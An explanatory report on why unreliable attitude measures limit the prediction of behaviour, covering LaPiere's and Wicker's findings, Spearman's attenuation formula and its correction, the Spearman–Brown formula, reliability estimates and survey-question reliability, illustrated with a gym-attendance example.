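# Predicting Behaviour from Attitudes: How Unreliable Measurement Limits the Forecast

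## The claim that unreliable attitude measures cannot predict behaviour

Social psychologists use the word *attitude* for a person's lasting tendency to favour or disfavour something, such as a church, a political party or regular exercise. Researchers cannot observe an attitude directly, so they infer it from what people say or do, most often from their answers to questions. Since the 1930s they have disagreed over how well those answers predict behaviour. One argument is that if a person's answers change from one occasion to the next for no lasting reason, they can hardly be a good guide to how that person will later behave.

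Suppose a gym manager wants to know which new members will keep coming. She gives each of them ten favourable statements about exercise, such as "I feel better after a workout", and scores them from 0 to 10 by how many they accept. The statements and the scoring rule together are an *attitude measure*. The behaviour she wants to predict is attendance, and each visit is one act. Her *criterion*, the measure of behaviour that she hopes the scores will predict, is the turnstile's count of each member's visits over the next three months. She computes the *correlation* between scores and visits, a number from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that visits rise in a straight line with the scores, while 0 means that high scorers come no more often than low scorers. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in attendance that the scores account for, so a correlation of .30 corresponds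 to 9 per cent.

If the manager handed out the same ten statements a fortnight later, some scores would change because one member had slept badly the first time and another had misread a line. This variation is *random error*, which differs from one measurement to the next and averages out over many. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that would recur on repetition, from 0 to 1. Psychologists usually estimate it by taking two sets of scores from the same people and correlating them. *Validity* is how well the questionnaire measures what the manager wants to measure. Her scores might be very reliable and still reflect members' wish to look keen, since that wish will affect their answers every time. This is *systematic error*, which repetition does not remove. The correlation between the scores and the criterion is the questionnaire's *predictive validity*.

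### From Thurstone to Wicker

In the late 1920s, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the field its first widely used method of measuring attitudes. He had a large group of judges sort statements about a topic such as prohibition into eleven piles, running from one extreme of opinion to the other. The judges' placements determined each statement's value, and a respondent's score was the median value of the statements he accepted. In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), Thurstone wrote that an opinion is only an index of an attitude, because a man may lie or soften his words out of courtesy. He did not accept the suggestion that deeds were safer evidence, since a politician can extend hospitality to someone he privately dislikes. He concluded that words and deeds are both fallible signs of the attitude behind them. He compared measuring an attitude to reading a thermometer, where the reading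 is distinct from the room's temperature and confidence in it comes from its agreement with other readings.

Thurstone also did not promise that attitude measures would predict conduct. He wrote that measuring a man's attitude through his opinions "does not necessarily mean the prediction of what he will do". But he did expect the two to be connected. *The Measurement of Social Attitudes* (1931) describes an attitude as potential action toward an object, and in the same year he thought a scale built from overt acts would probably correlate highly with one built from opinions.

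Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford University, published the best-known challenge in 1934. He had travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of strong anti-Chinese feeling, and recorded how hotels and restaurants received them. Only one of 251 establishments turned them away. Six months after the journeys, he wrote to the establishments and asked whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 replies, 118 (92 per cent) were refusals. Establishments that the couple had never visited gave similar answers, so the visits had probably not made the proprietors less willing to accept Chinese guests.

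The meaning of this result is less clear than its fame suggests. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) recounts an objection that Dillehay raised in 1973: the person who served the couple may not have been the person who answered the letter, and a waitress's courtesy does not contradict an owner's refusal. It also classes LaPiere's question as one about intention, since it asked what the establishment would do, not how anyone there felt about Chinese people. According to *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989), later writers commonly misread the study as proof that attitudes and behaviour diverge, when LaPiere had found a discrepancy between people's real tendency to act and what a questionnaire records. LaPiere's own words fit that reading. The proprietors had answered a phrase on paper, while the couple at the desk were well dressed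 and smiling, and he complained that social attitudes, as researchers obtained them, were "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation" (quoted in Sechrest, 2010, *Not all attitudes are created equal*).

LaPiere had questioned the validity of attitude measures. Reliability became prominent in 1946, when McNemar reviewed the research on attitude scales and opinion polls in *Opinion-Attitude Methodology*. He found that investigators usually had not established how well words correlated with deeds. The reported reliabilities of Thurstone-type scales were mostly between .70 and .90, typically in the low .80s. Much less was known about the reliability of the single questions pollsters used. One way to test such a question is to ask the same people again, but some researchers objected that opinions might really have changed in the meantime. McNemar asked how anyone could expect an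 opinion to correlate with a person's stable characteristics if it is "such a momentary thing" that people do not give the same answer twice.

McNemar asked about stable social or psychological characteristics and did not mention behaviour. Extending his question to behaviour requires assuming that time passes between the answer and the act. A gym member's mood on Tuesday evening may predict quite well whether she exercises that evening, but it will not predict much about her attendance in the spring.

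By the late 1960s researchers had published at least 45 studies that compared attitude scores with observed behaviour. They had used job satisfaction to predict absence from work, attitudes to trade unions to predict attendance at union meetings, and, in Corey's case, attitudes to cheating to predict cheating. Wicker (1969) reviewed these studies in *Attitudes versus Actions* and reported correlations that are "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". He therefore doubted whether people have stable underlying attitudes that shape both what they say and what they do. Ajzen and colleagues describe how much the review unsettled the discipline. Psychologists had been able to dismiss each negative study for its particular flaws, but they could not dismiss the whole collection that way. Wicker's selection of studies still drew criticism because he had relied mainly on experiments, and Frymier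 and Nadler (2017), in *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, record the objection that a laboratory may not resemble the situations in which attitudes guide people.

### The argument in steps

The argument from unreliability offers one explanation of Wicker's low correlations. It can be set out as follows.

1. Random error in a person's score has no lasting connection with that person, so it cannot help to forecast what the person does later.
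2. The larger the share of random error in a set of scores, the lower the correlation one can expect between those scores and any criterion.
3. Attitude measures contain a great deal of random error.
4. Attitude measures therefore predict behaviour poorly.

Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, point out that measurement error shuffles the rank order of individuals. Suppose one gym member's settled view of exercise would score 6 on the manager's scale and another's would score 5. If, by chance, the first scores a point lower on the day and the second a point higher, the manager will expect the wrong person to come more often. Over hundreds of members, these swaps do not cancel out, because each one weakens the match between the order of the scores and the order of the visits.

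Steps 1 and 2 follow from the definition of random error. Whether attitude measures contain a great deal of it is an empirical question, and the answer differs from one measure to another. A reliability of .80 means that four-fifths of the variation would recur, so a measure with that reliability is hard to describe as mostly noise. McNemar nevertheless found the reliability of Thurstone's scales not very satisfactory, and he thought that an old rule of thumb, by which .50 was good enough for comparing groups, had harmed the field. His figures came from comparing two parallel forms of a scale. Agreement between two forms shows that the instrument is consistent, but if people fill in both at about the same time, it does not show that the attitude lasts.

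The four steps omit a further assumption, that the attitude strongly influences the behaviour. Where it has little influence, even a flawless questionnaire will predict poorly, so a low correlation does not prove that a measure is unreliable. The Implicit Association Test, for example, infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures, and its inventors hoped it would predict behaviour where questionnaires had failed. Meissner and colleagues report that its scores usually reach acceptable reliability, yet their average correlation with behaviour and other criteria was only .27 in one meta-analysis and .14 in another. They add that some of the test's consistency may come from systematic error, such as differences in how people handle the sorting task.

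People state the conclusion in a strong form and a modest form. The strong form, that unreliable attitude measures *cannot* predict behaviour, follows only if reliability is zero. In a measure with a reliability of .50, half of the variation would recur, and that half could still be related to what people do. The strong form would hold if Wicker's more radical suspicion were right and people had no stable attitudes, because then no variation would recur. The modest form is that an unreliable measure predicts behaviour less well than an error-free measure of the same attitude would. This requires only some random error and some real connection between attitude and behaviour.

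The published correlations fit the modest form of the claim better. Even Wicker's range includes correlations well above zero, and Kraus, in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995), later found an average of .38. The literature review *Attitudes and behavior* likewise concludes that most studies show a positive relationship, but one too weak for answers to serve as "mechanical substitutes" for measures of behaviour. Some sociologists still hold something close to the strong form, though for other reasons. Jerolmack and Khan (2014) argued that self-reports are of limited value in explaining what people do, because people work out meaning and action together in particular situations, which a questionnaire leaves out. Better reliability would not answer this objection, which would apply even if every respondent gave identical answers twice.

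### Two gaps between answers and acts

LaPiere's hotel findings and Wicker's correlations show different kinds of discrepancy between attitudes and behaviour, though writers often cite them together as evidence for one phenomenon. Random error can account for Wicker's low correlations but not for LaPiere's findings.

In the gym example, the manager now asks four members how many times a month they will come. The table gives their forecasts and two imaginary records of how often they then came.

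| Member | Visits forecast | Visits made, record A | Visits made, record B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Carla | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| David | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| Average | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Correlation with forecast | | 1 | 0 |

Record A shows a level gap, with every member's forecast six visits too high. The forecasts are badly wrong, but they rank the members correctly, and a manager who subtracted six from each would make no mistakes. In record B, the average forecast is exactly right, but there is no correlation between forecasts and visits, so knowing what a member said doesn't help in guessing whether that member came more or less often than the others.

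Random error produces discrepancies like those in record B. It moves some people up and others down, which disturbs their order but leaves the average roughly the same. This lowers the correlation, an effect called *attenuation*, and the size of the drop depends on the reliabilities of the two measures. A level gap like the one in record A requires something that pushes most people in the same direction. McNemar noted that a constant error of four points on an attitude scale shifts the average but doesn't change anyone's rank, so the correlation stays the same.

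LaPiere found a level gap. Nearly every establishment served the couple, but more than nine in ten of those that replied said they would not. When answers fall into categories, random error can shift a percentage somewhat, because if almost everyone's true answer is yes, almost all errors will move answers away from yes. But if every proprietor had picked at random from the three replies LaPiere's letter offered (yes, no, and "depends upon the circumstances"), only about a third would have refused. Carelessness therefore cannot turn near-universal acceptance into 92 per cent refusal. If the replies were wrong, most were wrong in the same direction, and the explanation has to apply to most of the proprietors.

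LaPiere's figures also cannot establish a weak correlation. As Ajzen and colleagues note, nobody can expect a strong correlation where behaviour hardly varies, and in LaPiere's data only one establishment refused service in person. If it was among the 128 that replied and it also refused by letter, the correlation between refusing by letter and refusing in person is about .03. If it was one of the ten that gave some other answer, the correlation is about −.30. If it never replied, no correlation can be computed. Because the result depends so heavily on one establishment's reply, the study contains almost no information about whether establishments that were more hostile by letter were also more hostile in person.

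The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1963 that the discrepancy was only apparent, because it is easier to refuse "members of the Chinese race" in a letter than to turn away two people standing at the desk. A strongly prejudiced proprietor would refuse in both situations, an unprejudiced one in neither, and a moderately prejudiced one only by letter. On this account, both responses reflect one consistent attitude, and refusals are less common in person because they are harder to make. Howerton, Meltzer and Olson (2012) reported results from bed-and-breakfasts that fit this explanation. Establishments refused or ignored emailed requests for a honeymoon booking more often when the requests seemed to come from a man with a male partner, whereas a different sample of establishments accepted every caller who telephoned.

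Direct tests of Campbell's explanation have given mixed results. Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal (2004) asked people whether they would contribute to a scholarship fund, once hypothetically and once with real payment. If Campbell was right, those who agreed only hypothetically should have held moderate attitudes, but their attitudes were as favourable as those of people who agreed both times. Kaiser and Byrka had encouraging results when they ranked 50 environmental behaviours by difficulty to predict who would do which. Ajzen and colleagues consider the question open, but conclude that Campbell's account cannot explain every such case.

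The studies in Wicker's review mostly resemble record B. Typically, the researchers measured a general attitude, observed one act, and found that the people with more favourable scores were not reliably the ones who performed it. Ajzen and colleagues call this *evaluative inconsistency*, and use *literal inconsistency* for cases in which people say they will do a specific thing and then do otherwise. Attenuation is one possible cause of the low correlations in Wicker's studies. DeFleur and Westie, for example, measured white participants' attitudes towards Black Americans in general, and recorded whether each participant would agree to be photographed with a Black person of the opposite sex. Someone might decline for reasons that have little to do with the general attitude, and even a perfectly reliable scale of that attitude would not measure those reasons.

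## How measurement error lowers a correlation

Charles Spearman published the formula for attenuation, the lowering of a correlation by random error, in 1904. He had found that when he measured the same mental ability twice in the same people, the results did not agree perfectly, and he saw that the random variation behind this disagreement must also weaken the ability's correlation with anything else. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* dates the beginning of *classical test theory*, the standard mathematical account of measurement error in psychology, to Spearman's paper.

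### From scores to Spearman's formula

Classical test theory splits every score into two parts. For a gym member's score on the manager's questionnaire, call it X, the split is

X = T + e

T is the member's *true score*, the average she would get if she could answer the ten statements over and over with no memory of her earlier answers. The error e is the amount by which today's score differs from that average. "True" has a narrow meaning here, because T includes any systematic error, such as the effect of a member's wish to look keen.

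The number of visits, Y, splits in the same way:

Y = U + f

Even if the turnstile counts every visit correctly, three months is a short sample of a member's habits. U is the number of visits she would average over many such periods, and f is the effect of events particular to this period, such as flu or a broken-down car.

The theory then makes three assumptions:

1. Each member's errors average out at zero.
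2. Errors have no connection with true scores, so keen members are no more likely than reluctant ones to score too high by chance.
3. The errors in the two measures have no connection with each other. A member whose questionnaire score is too high by luck is no more likely than anyone else to have an unusually good three months at the gym.

The first two follow largely from the definition of a true score. The third could easily be false, and Traub calls it a crucial assumption.

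The derivation uses variance and covariance. The *variance* of a set of scores is their average squared difference from the mean, and its square root is the *standard deviation* (sd). The *covariance* of two measures is the average product of each person's differences from the two means. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

**Step 1: the variance.** Because T and e are unrelated, their variances add up:

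var(X) = var(T) + var(e)

Reliability is the share of this total that comes from true scores:

rel(X) = var(T) / var(X)

If the manager gives the questionnaire twice, the two sets of scores have only T in common, so their covariance is var(T) and their correlation is var(T) / var(X). Psychologists can therefore estimate reliability by correlating two sets of scores, even though nobody can observe a true score.

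**Step 2: the covariance.** Multiplying out T + e and U + f gives four terms:

cov(X, Y) = cov(T, U) + cov(T, f) + cov(e, U) + cov(e, f)

The second assumption makes the two middle terms zero, and the third makes the last term zero. Only cov(T, U) remains, so random error does not change the covariance.

**Step 3: the correlation.** Random error does increase the spread of both measures. From step 1, the standard deviation of the true scores is √rel(X) times that of the observed scores, and the same holds for visits. Dividing the unchanged covariance by the two larger standard deviations gives Spearman's result:

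corr(X, Y) = corr(T, U) × √(rel(X) × rel(Y))

Suppose members' true questionnaire scores have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, so the reliability is 4/5, or .80. Members' usual numbers of visits have a variance of 36, and chance adds another 36, so the reliability of the three-month count is .50. If the true correlation is .60, the covariance is .60 × 2 × 6 = 7.2. Dividing this by the product of the observed standard deviations, √5 and √72, gives about .38. The formula gives the same answer, .60 × √(.80 × .50) ≈ .38.

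Kraus's average correlation between attitudes and behaviour was also .38. The reliabilities in this example are invented, so the match is not evidence about his studies, but the example shows that ordinary amounts of error can turn a strong relation into a moderate one. The variation explained falls from 36 per cent to 14 per cent.

Most of that loss comes from the erratic attendance count, so a perfect questionnaire would raise the correlation only from .38 to .42. *A standard for test reliability in group research* similarly concludes from the formula that raising a measure's reliability beyond .80 has only a limited effect on a study's results.

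Measuring more gym members would not bring the correlation closer to its true value either. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, already contained a short version of the derivation and warned that merely increasing the number of observations does not remove the difference. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, make the same point about modern laboratory data. With 10,000 members instead of 100, the manager would know the correlation more precisely, but it would still be .38. She could be more confident that it is above zero, which is why extra participants can make up for low reliability in a significance test.

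Researchers can also produce attenuation in real data by deliberately lowering reliability. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports an analysis that did this by using only part of each person's data from tasks long enough to be highly reliable. When reliability was low, the average correlation between tasks was lower than in the full data, based on 1,000 repetitions at each level of reliability.

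### The highest correlation an unreliable measure allows

Spearman's formula sets a *reliability ceiling*. Even if the true correlation is perfect, the observed correlation can be expected to reach only √(rel(X) × rel(Y)). If the criterion is measured without error, the ceiling is the square root of the attitude measure's reliability. In *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data*, Alwin (1989) describes this as the upper limit that a survey question's reliability places on its correlations with other variables.

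A measure with a reliability of .50 can correlate at up to .71 with a perfectly measured criterion, even though it correlates only .50 with a repetition of itself. When a questionnaire is given twice, errors in both sets of scores lower the correlation between them, whereas only one set of errors lowers the correlation between a single administration and a perfect criterion.

The strong form of the argument therefore holds only if reliability is very close to zero. With a reliability of .10, the maximum correlation with a perfectly measured criterion is still .32, slightly above the level that Wicker said attitude studies rarely passed. The maximum falls to .10 only when reliability is .01. Attitude scales have usually been far more reliable than that. McNemar cited a reliability of .91 for the scale Corey used to measure students' attitudes to cheating, which puts the maximum at .95.

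Actual criteria are not perfectly reliable either, and erratic behaviour lowers the ceiling on the correlation further. If the attitude and behaviour measures both have a reliability of .50, the highest correlation to expect is .50. This ceiling applies to the whole population, and a small sample can exceed it by chance.

### What error can and cannot hide

Rearranging the formula gives Spearman's *correction for attenuation*, which estimates the true correlation from the observed one:

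corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(rel(X) × rel(Y))

In the gym example, dividing .38 by .63 recovers the true .60. Researchers still use the formula in this form. For example, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies it to two quantities computed from finite sets of documents, on the grounds that the observed correlation understates how closely they are related.

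Because the correction multiplies the observed correlation, it adds little to one that is near zero. An observed correlation of .10, with both reliabilities at .50, rises only to .20. For a true correlation of .60 to appear as .10, both reliabilities would have to be about .17. If the attitude scale had a respectable reliability of .80, the reliability of the behaviour measure would have to be about .03, meaning that almost all the variation in its scores would be random error.

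Error in the attitude scales alone cannot have concealed strong relations behind the near-zero correlations in Wicker's review. Either the relations were weak or the measures of behaviour were extremely unreliable. Such unreliability is a real possibility when behaviour is measured by a single act.

Unreliable measurement also limits correlations in research on reaction times. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink while the word spells out a different colour. The conflict slows them down and causes extra mistakes, but the observed correlation between these two costs is only about .3. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* examines whether unreliable measurement explains the low figure. The costs had reliabilities between .46 and .66 over three weeks, and correcting for this raises the correlation to about .5. Most of the variation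 in one cost is still unconnected with the other, and the study concludes that poor reliability is not a sufficient explanation.

### How adding questions raises reliability

In 1910 Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for how reliable a test becomes when it is lengthened. It explains why a ten-item scale can be reliable even when no single item is.

Take a single polling question with a reliability of .40. For simplicity, set the variance of the answers at 1, so that .40 comes from true scores and .60 from error. Now average the answers to ten such questions. Everyone's true score is the same in all ten, so its variance remains .40. The errors are independent and partly cancel, which divides their variance by ten and leaves .06. The reliability of the average is .40 / .46, or about .87. For k questions, each with reliability r, the *Spearman–Brown formula* is

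reliability of k questions = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table applies it to this polling question. The last column assumes a true correlation of .60 and a criterion without error.

| Number of questions | Reliability | Ceiling against a perfect criterion | Observed correlation if the true one is .60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .40 | .63 | .38 |
| 2 | .57 | .76 | .45 |
| 5 | .77 | .88 | .53 |
| 10 | .87 | .93 | .56 |
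| 20 | .93 | .96 | .58 |

The first few additional questions raise the observed correlation the most. Going from one question to five raises it by .15, while going from ten to twenty adds only .02.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the reliability of a single question from that of the full set. If the gym manager's ten statements together have a reliability of .80, a single statement would have about .29. A correction must therefore use the reliability for the same number of questions as the scores contain. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives this rule for measurements that average several runs of a computer model. In the bottom half of the table, a researcher who observed .56 with ten questions but divided by the square root of the single-question reliability would report a true correlation of .88 instead of .60.

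All this depends on the questions having the same true score and independent errors. Ten near-copies of one sentence would not have independent errors, because someone who misunderstood the first would probably misunderstand the rest in the same way. The errors would not cancel, and the scale would be less reliable than the formula predicts.

### What different estimates of reliability count as error

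So far, this report has treated a questionnaire's reliability as a single number, but psychologists estimate it in several ways. The results differ because each method counts different things as error.

With the *test–retest* method, the manager gives the same ten statements twice, perhaps a fortnight apart. With *parallel forms*, she writes a second set of ten statements, as similar as possible in content and difficulty, and correlates the scores on the two sets. *Internal consistency* needs only one set and one sitting. She might total the scores on the five odd-numbered statements and on the five even-numbered ones, correlate the two totals, and use the Spearman–Brown formula to work out the reliability of the full ten.

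A member's answers might vary for at least three reasons. One member slept badly and is gloomier than usual about everything on the form. Another misreads one statement and would misread it again next time. A third changes her mind about exercise during the fortnight.

| Method | Bad night's sleep | Statement always misread | Change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test–retest, two weeks apart | Error | Not error | Error |
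| Parallel forms, same sitting | Not error | Error | Has no effect |
| Parallel forms, two weeks apart | Error | Error | Error |
| Internal consistency | Not error | Error | Has no effect |

When an attitude questionnaire is used to forecast three months' attendance, the effect of a bad night's sleep on the answers should count as measurement error. High internal consistency does not rule out this error, because the same mood may affect all ten answers.

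Repeating the questionnaire has its own problems. Truman Kelley, who wrote an influential statistics textbook in 1923, rejected the method because people remember their earlier answers. If a member ticks a statement again because she remembers ticking it before, her error recurs and is counted as reliability. Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson agreed in 1937 that memory made retest figures too high, and they didn't think waiting longer would help, because people then change by different amounts. Spearman (1910) reports that earlier critics had also argued that practice and fatigue might change what was being measured the second time.

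Kuder and Richardson were not satisfied with split halves either, because ten statements can form two halves of five in 126 ways, and different splits can give quite different reliabilities. They derived formulas that use all the items at once to produce a single estimate for questions with two possible scores. *Coefficient alpha*, which most questionnaire studies report today, extends this approach to questions with more than two possible scores.

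Alwin weighed these options for surveys, which often include only one question per topic. An interviewer can hardly ask the same question twice in one conversation, and similar questions may get similar answers merely because they share a format or appear close together. Interviewing the same people again brings back the problems of memory and real change. Alwin thought both kinds of estimate were worth having, but concluded that repeated interviews are probably the better way to isolate random error.

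The choice of reliability estimate affects the corrected correlation. If the manager uses an internal-consistency figure, she does not correct for the weakening effect of people's moods, and her estimate will be too low. If she uses a retest after a period in which many members changed their minds, she treats that real change as error and may correct too much.

### When the correction misleads

The correction was controversial from the start. The statistician Karl Pearson had found a correlation of about .5 between brothers on every characteristic he examined, mental as well as physical. Spearman argued that measurement error had lowered the mental correlations. He corrected for it using reliabilities from his own work and put the true correlation for mental ability at .8. Pearson replied the same year that the formula was "clearly wrong", since it could produce correlations greater than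 1. He also thought that some of Spearman's observers agreed so poorly that they must be incompetent.

Pearson was mistaken about the formula. Spearman published a proof in 1907, and Yule's simpler proof followed in 1910. But the formula can still give a wrong answer when its inputs are poor or its assumptions fail.

If the same accident affects both measures, correcting for unreliability can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose the manager had no turnstile and asked members to recall their visits on the same form as the ten statements. A cheerful member might then overrate both her enthusiasm and her attendance. Suppose also that the true correlation is .20 and that the true scores on each measure have a variance of 1. Each measure also contains an independent error with variance .5 and a shared error from mood with variance .5, so its total variance is 2 and its retest reliability is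 .50. The shared error raises the covariance from .20 to .70, which makes the observed correlation .35. This is already above the true value, and the correction doubles it to .70.

Saccenti and colleagues derive the general formula for this situation and show that shared error can even make a negative true correlation appear positive. Brown reported finding connected errors in practice in 1913. Spearman replied that investigators should design better experiments, for instance by not giving both tests on a day when the person is ill. Better design remains the usual remedy. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* takes its two quantities from separate sets of documents to avoid shared error. Counting visits with a turnstile gives the gym manager similar protection, because a member's mood on the day of the questionnaire cannot alter the count of her later visits.

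A reliability estimate that is too low makes the corrected correlation too high. If the manager's questionnaire has a true reliability of .80 but she believes it is .60, she will correct a correlation of .38 to .69 instead of .60. Coefficient alpha can understate reliability when some items reflect the attitude more strongly than others, as Moss notes in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (2026). Other estimates are too high, which makes the corrected correlation too low. In simulations with a true correlation of .70 and ten two-option items per scale, *A Comparison of Modern and Popular Approaches to Calculating Reliability* found that one approximation gave corrected correlations of about .65 on average.

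The observed correlation and both reliabilities are estimates subject to sampling error. Moss points out that the usual confidence interval for a corrected correlation treats the reliabilities as exactly known. This makes little difference when they are fairly high and come from reasonably large samples. In one of his examples, a correlation of .38 between self-esteem and perseverance corrects to .53, and allowing for uncertain reliabilities widens the interval only from .49–.58 to .47–.59. In simulations with reliabilities of .60, a very strong true correlation and non-normal data, the usual 95 per cent interval contained the true correlation only 52 to 82 per cent of the time. Moss's interval, which allows for uncertain reliabilities, contained it 87 to 92 per cent of the time, still below the intended 95 per cent.

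Corrected correlations can exceed 1, as Pearson complained. Moss cites a study of 488 schoolchildren in which two self-concept questionnaires correlated .57, with alphas of .56 and .55, giving a corrected correlation of about 1.03. Spearman attributed such results to sampling error and recommended setting them to 1. Sampling error is a plausible explanation here, since Moss's interval extends down to .89. But understated reliabilities or correlated errors can also produce values above 1, and rounding down would then hide the problem.

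The difficulty becomes severe when reliabilities are close to zero. Li and Ni compared two scores for how hard individual images are for a neural network to learn, in a collection with 100 classes of about 500 images each. Both scores came from only two training runs, and some estimated reliabilities were near zero or even negative. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in size in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Li and Ni prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the correction's average squared error is infinite even if separate runs are used to estimate the correlation and the reliabilities, because an estimated reliability can fall arbitrarily close to zero and the formula divides by it.

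Their alternative is to correct only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then to use the highest plausible value of each reliability. In a simulation with 500 cases, this more than halved the average squared error of the uncorrected correlation. Such extreme results are unlikely with established attitude scales, which have reliabilities around .80. They are more likely with single questions and single acts, where researchers are also most tempted to correct because the correction would raise the correlation most.

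### Why the corrected figure does not improve the forecast

Suppose the manager's estimates are good, and she correctly concludes that the true correlation is .60. She has learned that members' settled attitudes are closely connected with their usual attendance. However, she cannot forecast attendance any better than before, because she has only members' observed scores, not their true scores, and the observed scores still correlate .38 with the turnstile count.

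The standard deviation of visits is about 8.5, which is the typical size of her error if she predicts the average for everyone. Using the questionnaire scores reduces the typical error to about 7.9. If she mistook .60 for the accuracy of her forecast, she would expect typical errors of 6.8 and would be overconfident about every member. Rescaling the scores would not help, since it leaves the correlation unchanged.

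A partial correction is reasonable when she wants to predict members' usual attendance and cares about this quarter's count only as a sample of it. She can then correct for the unreliability of the visits alone, which gives .38 / √.50 ≈ .54 as the correlation between her questionnaire scores and usual attendance. She should not also correct for error in the questionnaire, because every score she uses will contain that error.

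To improve the forecast itself, she has to collect better data, and she can use the formulas to calculate the gain in advance. Doubling the questionnaire to twenty equally good statements would raise its reliability from .80 to .89 and its correlation with three months' visits from .38 to .40.

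## Why people's answers to attitude questions vary

How much random error limits a forecast depends on how reliable attitude measures are. By 1946, researchers had plenty of evidence on the reliability of attitude scales. McNemar reviewed Thurstone's scales, which usually had reliabilities of .70 to .90, and a simpler kind that did about as well. For the simpler kind, Rensis Likert had respondents rate each statement in five steps, from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove", and added up the ratings. His three scales had only 12 to 24 statements, yet scores taken 30 days apart correlated between .79 and .91. When Likert and two colleagues scored ten of Thurstone's scales this way, the reliabilities rose from the .80s to the .90s.

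Not every scale was that reliable. H. H. Remmers and his students wrote statements that respondents could apply to any institution, so that one list would measure attitudes to war, marriage or Sunday observance. Respondents had to decide, for example, whether marriage "gives too little service". The scales' reliabilities had a median of about .70 and went as low as .07, even though the scales were longer than Thurstone's.

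### How reliable single questions are

Opinion polls usually rely on one question per issue. McNemar found a reliability figure for only one such question, which asked whether Roosevelt was doing a good, fair or bad job. Interviewers asked 286 people the question twice, three weeks apart, and 79 per cent gave the same answer both times. McNemar estimated that this was equivalent to a correlation of about .90. But the question had a reputation as one of the most stable, so he expected others to be less reliable. Even answers about car ownership, a plain fact, agreed only 86 per cent of the time.

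McNemar also cited a study by Hayes that compared people's answers to positively and negatively worded statements about the same issues. The answers correlated .60 to .70 on armaments and war debts, but only .10 to the .30s on five other issues. McNemar cautioned that a reversed statement is not exactly equivalent to the original, so these correlations may understate how consistent people's answers were.

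Alwin and Krosnick (1991) produced much better estimates in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*. They analysed 96 attitude questions from five American studies in which interviewers had asked the same people the same questions three times. The average reliability was .58, but it was about .50 in the election studies that left two years between interviews. Single questions are therefore much less reliable than a good scale, though the limit this sets on how well they can predict behaviour is still high.

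Reliability differed widely between topics. Questions about party loyalty and political candidates had reliabilities above .70. Those about government policy averaged .54, and those about whether people felt they had any political influence averaged .48.

Reliability also generally rose with the number of response options up to seven, and nine options were no better. But questions with three options were less reliable than those with two or four. Alwin and Krosnick suggest that, with three options, someone mildly in favour of a policy has to choose between a neutral answer that understates her view and a favourable one that overstates it, and may choose differently next time. Two options avoid this problem because she only has to say which side she is on.

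Seven-option questions with a verbal label on every option had an average reliability of .78, compared with .57 for those with labels only at the two ends. This comparison includes only 13 questions, and topic may explain part of the gap because surveys typically used full labels for party loyalty and ideology but mostly labelled only the ends for policy questions.

Reliability also depends on the respondents. In the election studies with two-year gaps, it rose from .46 among people who had not finished secondary school to .54 among those with a degree. In the 1980 study, which left about four months between interviews, the corresponding figures were .61 and .77. Age made no consistent difference, although the oldest respondents in the 1980 study were less reliable than average.

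### Three reasons for a changed answer

Suppose the gym manager asks members whether the gym should run more classes, and one member says yes in January and no in April. She may have taken "classes" to mean yoga the first time and spinning the second. She may have tried a class in February and hated it. Or she may have given classes no thought and picked an answer each time to avoid seeming rude. The manager can't tell from her two answers which of these happened.

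McNemar gives an example of a question that people understood differently. A Gallup poll had asked whether people would like to see "many changes or reforms" in the United States after the war. Government researchers repeated the question and then asked people what they had in mind. Sixty per cent had thought of domestic reforms, as Gallup intended, but a third had thought of something else, such as foreign affairs or better technology. Such vagueness produces random error only if the same person reads the question differently from one interview to the next. Someone who always thinks of technology will answer consistently, but the answers won't be about the domestic reforms Gallup meant.

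People's answers can change even when the question is clear and they have a settled attitude. Alwin and Krosnick describe the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's idea that most attitudes cover a range of acceptable positions. A member who would be happy with anything from two to five extra classes a week has a settled view, and the question "How many?" is clear. But she has to name one number, and may name a different one when asked again in April.

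### Separating error from change with three interviews

*A Theory of Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) points out that with only two interviews, researchers cannot distinguish random error from a real change of mind. A third interview can help, for example if a panel is interviewed in January, April and July. Random error is new in each interview, so it lowers the correlation between January and July no more than the correlation between January and April. Real changes usually accumulate, so more members will have changed their minds by July than by April, which lowers the correlation with January further.

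The sociologist David Heise turned this difference into a method in 1969. Let rel be the reliability of the manager's question, and let s₁₂ be the correlation between members' true scores in the first and second interviews, or *waves*. This is the attitude's *stability* over that period, and s₂₃ is its stability from the second wave to the third. If the reliability is the same each time, Spearman's formula gives

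corr(1, 2) = rel × s₁₂

corr(2, 3) = rel × s₂₃

corr(1, 3) = rel × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities:

rel = corr(1, 2) × corr(2, 3) / corr(1, 3)

Suppose answers three months apart correlate .40 and answers six months apart correlate .32. The reliability is then .40 × .40 / .32 = .50, and the stability over three months is .40 / .50 = .80. With only two interviews, the manager would have taken .40 as the reliability and counted some real changes of mind as measurement error.

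The table shows how much depends on the correlation between the first and last waves. In each row, answers in neighbouring waves correlate .40.

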